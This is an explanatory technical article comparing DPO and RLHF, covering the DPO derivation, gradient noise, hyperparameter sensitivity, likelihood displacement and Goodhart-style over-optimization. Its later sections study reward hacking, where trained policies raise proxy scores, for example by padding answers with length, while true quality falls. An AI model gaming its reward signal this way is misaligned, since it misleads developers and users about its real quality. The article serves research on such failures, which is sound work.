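# Two senses of "stable" in claims about DPO: smooth training and robustness to Goodhart effects

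## How RLHF and DPO learn from preferences

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on human judgments about which of two responses is better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), then the usual way of training on such judgments. Both methods start from a model that developers have already trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text and usually fine-tuned on example responses that people wrote.

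*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) points out that the usual loss for training a model to imitate examples does not distinguish important errors, such as invented facts, from trivial ones, such as the wrong choice among synonyms. People can easily tell the two apart when they compare responses, and comparing responses is often less work than writing a good one.

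### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses to it and a label marking the better one. Stiennon and colleagues used Reddit posts as prompts and short summaries as responses. In one post, a 20-year-old man asks for tips before a first date at the beach. One model summary mentions the first date, the beach and his question about what to bring. Another adds that the couple will cycle there and that he is nervous. A labeler must judge which summary would better convey the post to someone who cannot read it. The team released 64,832 such comparisons.

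Labelers can also rank more than two responses at once. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI models presented in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), labelers ranked four to nine responses per prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. They agreed with one another a little under three quarters of the time, so it is better to treat a label as a noisy observation than as a fact.

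The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, is the standard way to handle that noise. It assigns each response a hidden score r and makes the probability of preferring one response depend on the difference between the scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here x is the prompt and y₁ and y₂ are the responses. With equal scores, each response wins half the time. A lead of one point gives a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten points to both changes nothing. The DPO derivation depends on this property. The model is an idealization. For example, it doesn't fit someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, because no single set of scores can produce that pattern.

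### The reward model and the RLHF objective

Nobody can observe the hidden scores, so RLHF estimates them with a second network, the reward model. Developers typically take a copy of the fine-tuned language model and replace its output layer with one that produces a single number. They then train it on the preference pairs with this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

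The preferred response is y_w, the rejected one is y_l, and φ is the network's parameters. The loss is small when the reward model scores the preferred response well above the rejected one, and large when it scores the rejected one higher. The trained reward model predicts people's preferences only roughly. In a test by the InstructGPT team, reward models correctly predicted 72% of the choices made by the labelers whose data they were trained on, and about 70% of those made by other labelers.

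The next stage trains the language model itself, which the literature calls the policy because it defines a probability for every possible response to a prompt. The reference policy, π_ref, is the model as it stood before this stage. RLHF looks for the policy π that maximizes expected reward minus β times a KL divergence:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

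KL divergence measures how far the trained policy has moved from the reference policy. It is the average, over responses the trained policy generates, of the natural logarithm of the trained policy's probability for the response divided by the reference policy's. If the two policies are identical, the divergence is zero. If the trained policy is ten times as likely as the reference policy to produce each of its typical responses, the divergence is about 2.3. The coefficient β sets how much reward is subtracted per unit of divergence, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference.

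Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of response, and it keeps the policy's outputs similar to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are more trustworthy. The InstructGPT team added the penalty for the second reason, which they described as "to mitigate overoptimization of the reward model". RLHF therefore included a partial defense against flaws in its own reward signal.

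### What PPO does

A policy generates text by picking one discrete token after another, and ordinary gradient methods cannot differentiate through those picks. RLHF therefore needs a reinforcement learning algorithm, and the early systems used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a general-purpose algorithm from 2017. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, sets out the loop in detail. In outline:

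1. The policy generates responses to a batch of prompts.
2. The reward model scores each response, and the algorithm subtracts the KL penalty.
3. A value function, which is another large network, predicts at each token how much reward is still to come. Comparing the prediction with the reward that actually follows gives the "advantage", an estimate of whether a token turned out better or worse than expected.
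4. The algorithm raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the rest. If a token's probability has already moved past a set limit in the desired direction, PPO stops pushing it further. This clipping prevents very large updates.

After a few gradient steps, the loop starts again with new responses. Data sampled from the model as it trains is called on-policy.

PPO needs a lot of memory because it keeps at least four models loaded. Santacroce, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient RLHF*, put its memory use at more than three times that of supervised fine-tuning. They estimated that a model with seven billion parameters would need 220 gigabytes, when a single high-end GPU of the time held 80. The standard setup has not changed, and *RPEG* (2026), a paper on the cost of training reasoning models, lists the same four models. Some newer algorithms, such as Group Relative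 Policy Optimization (GRPO), do not use the value function.

### Deriving DPO

Rafailov and colleagues start from the same objective as RLHF and derive, in four steps, a loss that needs neither a separate reward model nor PPO. To illustrate the steps, suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B, the reference policy gives each a probability of 50%, the reward is 1 for A and 0 for B, and β is 1.

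The first step is to solve the objective exactly. Some algebra turns "maximize reward minus β times KL" into "minimize the KL divergence between π and one particular distribution", plus a term that π cannot affect. A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions match, so the optimal policy must be that distribution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

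The optimal policy's probability for each response is the reference policy's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then divided by Z(x) so that the probabilities sum to one. In the toy case, the weights before division are about 1.36 for A and 0.5 for B, so Z is 1.86 and the optimal policy chooses A 73% of the time. With β at 0.1, it would choose A more than 99.99% of the time.

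Earlier work had derived this formula, but it is hard to use directly because Z(x) is a sum over every response the model could give. For real text, that sum has far too many terms to compute.

The second step turns the formula around. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

so that the optimal policy now determines the reward. For response A the two terms are 0.38 and 0.62, which add up to the original reward of 1. For B they are −0.62 and 0.62, which add up to 0.

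The third step removes Z(x). The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Since Z(x) depends only on the prompt, the same term appears in both rewards and cancels. In the toy case, 0.38 − (−0.62) = 1, which is the correct difference, and calculating it doesn't require Z.

What remains is to fit the policy to the labels. The fourth step puts the policy in training, π_θ, in the place of the unknown optimum and asks it to make the observed preferences as probable as possible:

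$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,\ell_\theta(x,y_w) - \beta\,\ell_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big], \qquad \ell_\theta(x,y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

This is the reward model's loss with the reward replaced by β times a log-ratio of probabilities. It is an ordinary classification loss, and developers can minimize it on a fixed set of pairs (offline data) without generating text during training. If labelers in the toy case prefer A 73% of the time, minimizing the loss produces a policy that chooses A 73% of the time, as the RLHF objective would.

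| Model in memory | Role | PPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | generates responses; the model that developers want | trained | trained |
| Reference policy | anchor for the KL penalty | frozen | frozen |
| Reward model | scores responses | frozen | absent |
| Value function | predicts reward still to come | trained | absent |

Developers using DPO do not even have to keep the reference policy in memory during training. Lambert notes that they can compute its probabilities for the whole dataset beforehand, which halves peak memory use.

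The equivalence with RLHF assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the reference policy gives every response a nonzero probability. It also concerns only the optimum, so actual PPO and DPO training runs may well end at different policies even if they use the same finite set of preference pairs.

### The implicit reward

The quantity that took the reward's place in the loss has a name of its own. The implicit reward of a response is

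$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Anyone who has both the trained policy and the reference policy can compute this reward for any response, including responses not in the preference data. A policy trained with DPO is therefore also a reward model, hence the 2023 paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model". Rafailov and colleagues also prove that, under the conditions above, any reward function can be written in this form, up to a constant for each prompt that affects neither the predicted preferences nor the optimal policy.

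DPO does away with the separate reward network but still fits a reward to human labels. Lambert thinks people often misunderstand this, since it is easy to see DPO as training only a policy. The reward is only as good as the labels and the fit.

### Goodhart's law and the word "stable"

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Preference training is vulnerable to this problem because nobody can write down exactly what people want from a response. Lambert calls preference data "the proxy signal we use to tune our models". The proxy is whatever training optimizes, and it is meant to measure true quality.

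Length is the clearest example. Raters slightly prefer longer answers, perhaps with good reason, since longer answers often contain more information. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how this preference affects RLHF. On WebGPT, a dataset of long-form answers to open questions, training with PPO raised the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens, and the reward rose with it. Among answers of similar length, only 2% of the gain in reward remained, though about half remained on technical questions from the site Stack Exchange. The preference for length persists in recent data. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), a study of clinical answers, the preferred responses were systematically longer even where they did no better on the criteria that matter for safety.

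In the abstract of the DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues describe RLHF as "a complex and often unstable procedure" and DPO as "stable, performant, and computationally lightweight". "Stable" has two possible meanings here. An engineer who has watched PPO runs collapse will probably take it to mean that training goes smoothly, with little noise in the gradients, little sensitivity to settings and no breakdown halfway through (optimization stability). A reader with Goodhart's law in mind could take it to mean that true quality does not fall as training optimizes harder for a flawed preference signal (Goodhart robustness). The first property does not imply the second, because a training run can go smoothly and still produce a model that pads every answer.

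## What optimization stability means and how far DPO has it

Optimization stability is a property of training runs, and engineers can measure it in four ways:

- gradient noise, meaning how far the update from one batch of data strays from the average update;
- spread across seeds, meaning how much the results of otherwise identical runs differ when only the random seed changes (the seed fixes the order of the data and other chance elements);
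- sensitivity to settings, above all β and the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step;
- collapse, meaning that a run breaks down and leaves a model that writes nonsense or does worse than before training.

DPO does very well on gradient noise, but its record on the other three is weaker or less well documented.

### Why PPO's gradient is noisy

Rafailov and colleagues trace PPO's instability to Z(x), the normalizing term from the DPO derivation. In section 5.2 of their paper, they rewrite the RLHF objective as

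$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[r_\phi(x,y) - \beta\log Z(x) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big]$$

The term β log Z(x) is constant for each prompt, so it doesn't change which policy is best. But PPO estimates its gradient from sampled responses, and without a good estimate of this term, the gradient can vary a great deal from sample to sample. The value function can supply the estimate, but it may be hard to train. Some earlier teams instead subtracted the reward of a human-written response, which amounts to estimating the term from a single sample.

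Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, A with a reward of 10 and B with a reward of 9, and the policy gives each a probability of 0.5. The policy's only parameter is the log-odds of A (the logarithm of the ratio of A's probability to B's). Training has just begun, so the policy equals the reference policy and the KL penalty contributes nothing.

The simplest policy-gradient method samples one response and multiplies its reward by the slope of its log-probability. That slope is +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B, so the gradient estimate is +5 when the method samples A and −4.5 when it samples B. The estimates average to the correct value, +0.25, but each is 18 or 20 times as large as that, and half have the wrong sign. Even averaging over a batch of 64 samples would still give the wrong sign about 35% of the time.

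Nearly all of this noise comes from the part of the reward that A and B share. Subtracting a baseline of 9.5 leaves +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B, so the gradient is +0.25 whichever response the method samples. This removes the noise without changing the mean. The term that Rafailov and colleagues point to, β log Z(x), does almost as well. With β at 1, it is 9.62 here, and subtracting it gives gradients of +0.19 for A and +0.31 for B.

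### The DPO gradient

DPO needs no sampling to train on this pair. If A is the preferred response, the push on the log-odds at the start of training is 0.5β every time. In general, the gradient of the DPO loss is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[w\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big], \qquad w = \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)$$

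Training moves against this gradient, so each pair pushes the probability of the preferred response up and that of the rejected one down. The weight w always lies between 0 and 1. It starts at 0.5 because every implicit reward is zero before training. It drops to 0.12 when the policy ranks a pair correctly by two points of implicit reward, and rises to 0.88 when the policy ranks the pair wrongly by the same margin. Pairs therefore get less weight as the policy learns them. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without the weight can cause the language model to degenerate.

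Over a whole dataset, the DPO gradient contains noise because labelers disagree. A's reward is one point higher, so A wins 73% of comparisons, and a randomly drawn label pushes the log-odds by +0.5β or −0.5β, with a mean of 0.23β. The standard deviation is about twice the mean, compared with 19 times the mean for the policy gradient without a baseline. DPO's noise also doesn't depend on the general level of the rewards, whereas raising both rewards by ten points would roughly double the noise in that policy gradient.

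If the preference is reversed, so that the worse response, B, wins the comparison, DPO's push is −0.5β. The push is as free of noise as before, but training will now proceed smoothly toward the worse response. Low gradient noise means that training follows the labels precisely, whether or not they are right.

### Reducing the noise in reinforcement learning

The example also suggests that a better baseline and a bigger batch could help without giving up reinforcement learning. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) tried both in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* They started from ordinary PPO with a batch size of 64 and added three changes cumulatively. First, advantage normalization rescales the advantages in each batch so that they average zero, which removes a shared offset like the 9.5 in the example. Second, larger batches average out more of the remaining noise. Third, they made the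 reference policy a slow moving average of the trained policy, because a fixed reference can hold the policy too close to its starting point on hard tasks.

| Training | Dialogue (reward score) | APPS, introductory | APPS, competition | CodeContest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 0.532 | 38.6% | 3.9% | 12.0% |
| PPO, batch of 64 | 0.706 | 18.0% | 1.1% | 7.7% |
| + advantage normalization | 0.716 | 38.1% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
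| + large batch | 0.716 | 42.3% | 7.5% | 19.6% |
| + moving-average reference | 0.718 | 44.4% | 9.1% | 21.4% |

APPS and CodeContest are collections of programming problems, and the percentages are the share that the model solved within five attempts (APPS) or 1,000 attempts (CodeContest). Basic PPO cut the success rate on introductory problems by more than half, and advantage normalization alone brought it almost back to its starting level. The early failure was one of optimization, not of a badly learned reward model, because the reward for code came from running test cases. On dialogue, basic PPO already worked well and the changes added little. Xu and colleagues give one figure per setting, without a spread over seeds, so some of the smaller differences may be chance.

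Simpler algorithms get a baseline without training a value function. The leave-one-out version of REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method used in the example above, samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each one's reward with the average reward of the others. With two samples in the example, drawing both A and B gives a push of +0.5, and drawing the same response twice gives zero. The mean is still 0.25, and neither case pushes in the wrong direction. GRPO similarly subtracts the average reward of a group of responses and usually divides by the group's standard deviation.

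The DPO paper was therefore right about the source of the noise, but its diagnosis applies to reinforcement learning with a poor baseline, and a good baseline now takes little compute. DPO's advantage in gradient noise is probably much smaller over a well-configured reinforcement learning run than over the PPO runs of 2023.

### Seeds, learning rates and β

There is little evidence on how much DPO's results vary between seeds. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tests three DPO variants on a one-billion-parameter model, comparing each with a DPO run that used the same seed. The win rates were similar across the two seeds tested. But two seeds are very few, and the test measures how steady the variants' lead over DPO is, so it gives little evidence of how much DPO itself varies.

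Researchers have studied sensitivity to settings much more thoroughly. Rafailov and colleagues reported that DPO matched or beat strong baselines "with almost no tuning of hyperparameters". But Lambert recalls in his textbook chapter *Direct Alignment Algorithms* that people took a while after DPO's release in May 2023 to work out the right data and settings, specifically "surprisingly low learning rates". The open model Zephyr started the run of popular DPO-trained models that October.

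Later experiments show how low these rates are. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, searched learning rates between 3×10⁻⁷ and 1×10⁻⁶ for DPO and seven other direct methods. Their rate for the preceding supervised fine-tuning was 6×10⁻⁶, 6 to 20 times higher. Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues found a wider gap in a sweep published in October 2026, *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*. They fine-tuned their models at 3×10⁻⁵, and the DPO rate that gave their four-billion-parameter model the best chat quality was 4×10⁻⁷, 75 times lower.

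The sweep by Mahadik and colleagues is the most detailed evidence on how much the choice of learning rate and β matters. They trained five sizes of the open model Qwen3, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on a grid of both settings and scored the results on eleven benchmarks. For the four-billion-parameter model, the best and worst settings were about 295 Elo points apart. Elo converts rating gaps into win probabilities, and this gap means the best version would beat the worst 84.5% of the time. DPO's whole improvement over the starting model was smaller, at 176 points, and the worst settings made the model worse than it was before DPO.

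Good settings didn't carry over reliably to other model sizes or preference datasets. They also depended on the goal. For the four-billion-parameter model, the best learning rate for a set of fixed capability tests was five times the best rate for chat. Tuning DPO need not take much compute, though, since runs stopped after 20–30% of training gave useful information about which settings would do best.

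The sweep also suggests that a smoothly falling loss curve is weak evidence that the model is getting better. Developers often judge a run by its validation loss, which is the training loss computed on pairs held out from training. When Mahadik and colleagues selected the run with the lowest validation loss, its chat quality averaged 0.62 on a scale where 0 is the best available run and 1 the worst. This is partly because the DPO loss contains β, which makes losses at different values of β hard to compare. Yet even among runs with the same β, the rank correlation between low loss and overall quality ranged from −0.67 to 0.67 across model sizes.

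Gorbatovski and colleagues found that tuning can matter more than the choice between direct methods. For each method, they tried at least six values of β with four learning rates. On summarization, the eight tuned methods won between 87.2% and 92.6% of comparisons, a range of 5.4 points. One of them, ASFT, originally had no coefficient like β. Adding and tuning one raised its win rate by 43.4 points. With an eight-billion-parameter model on more varied tasks, methods that compare the two responses in a pair, as DPO does, beat methods that score each response separately, even after tuning.

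DPO is not always sensitive to its hyperparameters. In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026), changing the learning rate or β made only a modest difference. The task was to decide whether two sentences are paraphrases, with the correct label as the preferred response and the wrong label as the rejected one. Choosing between labels leaves much less room for things to go wrong than open-ended chat does. Lambert also considers β easier to tune in DPO than in reinforcement learning in many ways, though he says the best value depends on the model and the data.

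### Likelihood displacement

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between two log-ratios. A policy that raises the preferred response's log-probability by 1 and lowers the rejected one's by 1 gets the same loss as a policy that lowers the preferred one's by 1 and the rejected one's by 3. DPO training often makes both responses less likely, with the rejected one falling further. The fall in the preferred response's probability is usually called likelihood displacement.

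It cannot happen in the two-response example, because whatever B loses A must gain. With more responses, the probability can go elsewhere. Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, derived when this happens. Write g_w for the gradient of the preferred response's log-probability and g_l for the rejected one's. After one small DPO step, the two log-probabilities change in proportion to

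$$\Delta \log\pi(y_w) \propto \lVert g_w\rVert^2 - g_w\cdot g_l, \qquad \Delta \log\pi(y_l) \propto g_w\cdot g_l - \lVert g_l\rVert^2$$

The product g_w · g_l measures how much the two gradients overlap. If it is larger than the squared length of g_w, the preferred response loses probability. For example, suppose g_w has length 1, g_l has length 2, and the cosine between them is 0.8. The product is then 1.6, so the log-probability of the preferred response changes by 1 − 1.6 = −0.6 and that of the rejected one by 1.6 − 4 = −2.4. The loss still falls because it depends only on the gap between them, which grows by 1.8.

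The preferred and rejected responses often share many words because they answer the same prompt. When they do, lowering the probability of the rejected response also lowers that of the preferred one. When Jian and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters, the preferred response's probability rose slowly for a few steps and then fell, while the rejected response's probability fell throughout.

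Experiments in very simple settings have produced extreme cases. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) trained three models on a single prompt with one-word responses such as "Yes", "Sure", "No" and "Never". The preferred word's probability fell by between 0.21 and 0.96 in every run. When the preferred and rejected words were close in meaning, the lost probability often went to words with the opposite meaning.

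A single DPO step is usually harmless, according to *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025). In its experiment on 64 prompts, one step made the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely, as intended. It also raised the probability of other responses that resembled the preferred one. The researchers suggest that this spillover could add up to displacement over a large dataset. That would fit the gradual onset that Jian and colleagues saw, but it can't be the whole explanation, because displacement also occurred in the runs with only one prompt.

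Displacement looks like steady drift rather than gradient noise. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) reports that 99.63% of the preferred responses that lost probability in the first pass through the data kept losing it in each of the next three passes. In the experiments for *DPO-Shift* (2025), the average log-probability of both preferred and rejected responses fell on test data as well as on the training pairs. The gap between the two can keep widening and the loss can keep falling while this happens, so a developer who watches only the loss won't notice the displacement.

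Lambert writes that the practical effect of this is not well known. A fall in the probability of one answer may not matter if the model moves to an equally good answer in different words.

### The 3D-Properties experiments

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, see displacement as part of a wider instability in DPO. They argue that the rejected response's probability drops much faster than the preferred response's probability changes, so training does little more than suppress rejected responses. Eventually the preferred response's probability falls too, and probability spreads to responses outside the data.

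Their argument starts from the slope of the loss with respect to each response's probability. The slope is steeper for the rejected response than for the preferred one by a factor equal to the preferred probability divided by the rejected probability. If the preferred response has a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.0001, the factor is 4,000.

This is correct but easy to read too much into, because training does not adjust response probabilities directly. It adjusts parameters, which behave more like the log-odds in the two-response example. If β is 0.1 in that example and training has pushed B down to 1%, the slope with respect to B's probability is 39 times its initial value, but the gradient on the log-odds has shrunk by 23%. In an appendix, Yan and colleagues derive a similar result for individual tokens. They find that the gradients from preferred and rejected responses are on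 the same scale, so DPO may not cause numerical instability at that level, but they maintain that the effect still matters over whole responses.

To observe the process, Yan and colleagues trained a small network on four prompts with ten possible responses. Four responses were preferred, four were rejected, and two never appeared in the data. The preferred responses gained probability at first, then lost it once the rejected ones were close to zero. However, the network saw the same pairs hundreds of times, whereas developers typically run DPO for a single pass. Yan and colleagues say that the toy model amplifies the effect.

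They also tested Baichuan2 models with 13 and 33 billion parameters on mathematics, varying where the responses in each pair came from. GPT-4 graded the answers. The table gives the share that received full marks, averaged over two test sets.

| Preferred responses from | Rejected responses from | 13B model | 33B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| (before DPO) | (before DPO) | 32.2% | 44.5% |
| Baichuan2-33B | Baichuan2-33B | 37.1% | 47.5% |
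| dataset solutions | Baichuan2-33B | 32.9% | 44.2% |
| Baichuan2-33B | an older Qwen model | 28.3% | 44.5% |
| dataset solutions | an older Qwen model | 26.8% | 46.6% |

Whether DPO helped or harmed the smaller model depended on the source of the data. The source made little difference for the larger model, and pairs made up entirely of outside responses gave its second-best result. The 13B model also learned from the 33B model's responses, so its data was only approximately on-policy.

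The probabilities partly fit the theory. As Yan and colleagues predicted, the rejected responses lost the least probability in the setting that gave the best results. But for both models, that was also the only setting in which the preferred responses lost probability. They became more likely in the other three. These small losses suggest that mild displacement is compatible with successful training.

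If the falling probability of rejected responses is the main problem, slowing that fall should help. Yan and colleagues tried this by giving the rejected response a smaller coefficient than the preferred one, 0.08 instead of 0.1. On one of the mathematics test sets, the 33B model's share of full marks rose from 29.9% with ordinary DPO to 30.1%, a difference too small to show whether the change helped. Their appendix also gives the learning rate as 5×10⁻⁷ in one place and 5×10⁻⁶ in another. Results in the Qwen3 sweep depend strongly on the learning rate, so this tenfold discrepancy makes the experiments harder to interpret.

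Another of their tests compared DPO with reward-model training. Both started from the 33B model and used the same general preference data, and the team tracked how often each ranked the preferred response above the rejected one. The reward model's accuracy curve was fairly smooth, while DPO's fluctuated noticeably. This is evidence that DPO is less stable than reward modeling, the first half of RLHF. The test leaves out the PPO stage, where the instability that Rafailov and colleagues complained about arises.

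DPO training can also collapse. Xu and colleagues used DPO to train a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model on correct and incorrect programs from CodeContest. Before DPO, the model solved 15.2% of the test problems when it generated 1,000 programs for each and could submit ten. After one pass through the data, it solved none, and many of its programs were meaningless. When the researchers instead trained it on its own programs, labeled by running the tests, it solved only 3.2%.

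## What robustness to Goodhart effects means

Preference training can make a model worse in two different ways. In a collapse, the proxy score that training is supposed to raise falls along with quality. In exploitation, the proxy score keeps rising but quality does not. Telling the two apart requires plotting both the proxy score and true quality against optimization pressure, which increases when developers train for longer, lower β or otherwise let the policy move further from the reference policy.

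A method is robust to Goodhart effects over a range of optimization pressure if true quality does not fall within that range as training pushes the proxy up. Over-optimization begins where more pressure starts to lower true quality. Anyone who calls a method robust therefore has to name the proxy, measure true quality separately, and state the range of pressure the claim covers, since a method could easily be robust at a KL divergence of 5 but not at 50.

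Researchers define over-optimization slightly differently. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, describe it as a regime in which raising the proxy reward strictly lowers the true reward. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, also count cases where true quality levels off. The stricter definition is easier to test, but it excludes runs in which a lot of further optimization brings no gain in true quality.

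### The gold-model experiment

Tracking true quality through a whole training run would take a very large number of human judgments. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the cost by letting a model stand in for the humans:

1. They took a reward model with six billion parameters from the InstructGPT work and treated its scores as the truth. This is the "gold" reward model.
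2. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred.
3. The team trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels and kept the rest for validation.
4. PPO trained a policy to score well on a proxy. The gold model scored the policy's responses along the way, but those scores played no part in training.

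The team plotted both scores against d, the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the initial one. The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. For reinforcement learning, this formula fitted the gold score well:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

R is the gain in gold score over the initial policy, in units of the gold score's standard deviation, and log is the natural logarithm. The constants a and b come from fitting the curve to the data. Roughly, a sets how fast quality improves early on, and b sets how fast the improvement wears off. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.25, the formula gives:

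| d | KL divergence | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 2.7 | 7.4 | 0.68 (peak) |
| 5 | 25 | 0.49 |
| 7.4 | 55 | 0 |
| 10 | 100 | −0.76 |

The slope of the curve is a − b − b log d, so the gain peaks when log d = a/b − 1. It returns to zero when log d = a/b. Here a/b = 2, so the peak is at d ≈ 2.7 and the gain returns to zero at d ≈ 7.4. Beyond that distance, the policy is worse than it was before training, even though its proxy score is higher than ever. For any positive a and b, the gain returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak.

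Lowering b from 0.25 to 0.2 moves the peak from a KL of 7.4 to about 20 and raises its height from 0.68 to 0.90. In the experiments, b fell smoothly as the proxy model grew, while the same value of a worked for all proxy sizes. Larger proxies could therefore be optimized against further before quality began to fall.

Such curves average over many prompts, and on a single prompt the gold score can fall and then rise again. Gao and colleagues asked a model "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and used a 12-million-parameter proxy to pick the best of n answers. From 10 answers it picked "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. From 100 it picked an answer about a tornado, which raised the proxy score to 0.90 and lowered the gold score to −0.34. From 30,000 it picked one about a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55, higher than for the sponge. The gold model evidently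 makes mistakes too, but the experiment uses its scores as the ground truth.

Gao and colleagues also think the law probably fails for very small departures from the initial policy, because its slope is infinite at d = 0. They warn against using KL to compare the amount of optimization across algorithms. PPO used far more KL than best-of-n selection, both to improve the gold score and to over-optimize. RLHF and DPO policies at equal KL are therefore equally far from the initial policy, but they may differ in how strongly they optimized the proxy.

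The KL penalty also did not make the proxy more robust in their runs. At a given distance, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty acted much like stopping training early. They caution that this result may be sensitive to the settings.

The amount of preference data also matters. Aouad and colleagues repeated the gold-model test with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, selecting among sampled responses instead of training a policy. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. The highest gold score they reached grew with the square root of log M, so each doubling of the data added a little less than the one before. Their theory implies that the KL budget should grow roughly with log M, so a KL distance that is safe with one dataset may be too large with a smaller one.

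### What the proxy is without a reward model

In RLHF the proxy is easy to identify because the reward model is a separate network whose scores researchers can plot. DPO has no separate reward model, and Rafailov et al. (2024) call reward hacking "not well-defined" for direct methods. At least three things could serve as the proxy in DPO, and each gives over-optimization a different meaning.

| Candidate proxy | What would count as over-optimization |
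|---|---|
| Implicit reward | The policy assigns ever higher implicit reward to its own responses while their true quality falls |
| Preference labels | The policy fits the labels better while the responses it generates get worse |
| Evaluation judge | The judge's win rate rises while the people who use the model find it worse |

The implicit reward looks like the natural counterpart of a reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) uses it this way when it describes DPO's implicit reward as deviating from human intent at higher KL budgets. But the policy and its implicit reward are two descriptions of the same network, so the target moves whenever the policy does. The average implicit reward of the policy's own responses is, by definition,

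$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\hat r_\theta(x,y)\big] = \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

For a fixed β, a rise in this proxy means only that the policy has moved away from the reference. The proxy's values aren't comparable across different β. A policy with β = 0.1 and a KL of 20 has the same average implicit reward, 2, as a policy with β = 0.5 and a KL of 4. The implicit reward on the dataset's preferred responses often falls during training because of likelihood displacement.

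Preference labels avoid these problems because they are fixed before training. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) identify the finite offline dataset as the proxy for methods trained on fixed data, just as the learned reward model is the proxy for on-policy methods. They adapted the gold-model design by relabeling existing datasets with a gold preference model of 11 billion parameters. They then optimized one policy against a smaller preference model trained on the new labels and trained another directly on those labels. Finally, they used the gold model to judge the responses from both policies.

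Labels cover only the responses in the dataset, whereas quality depends on what the policy writes. The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two responses in a pair, so a policy can keep fitting the labels perfectly while its probability moves to responses that nobody has labeled. Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, call the result a "reward-hacking effect even without a reward model". If those unlabeled responses are worse, this counts as over-optimization, with the labels as the proxy.

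Researchers usually measure true quality with an evaluation judge. Rafailov and colleagues, for instance, used win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of Gao and colleagues' gold score. The judge becomes a proxy once developers use it to choose β, the dataset or when to stop training, because each choice favors whatever the judge rewards.

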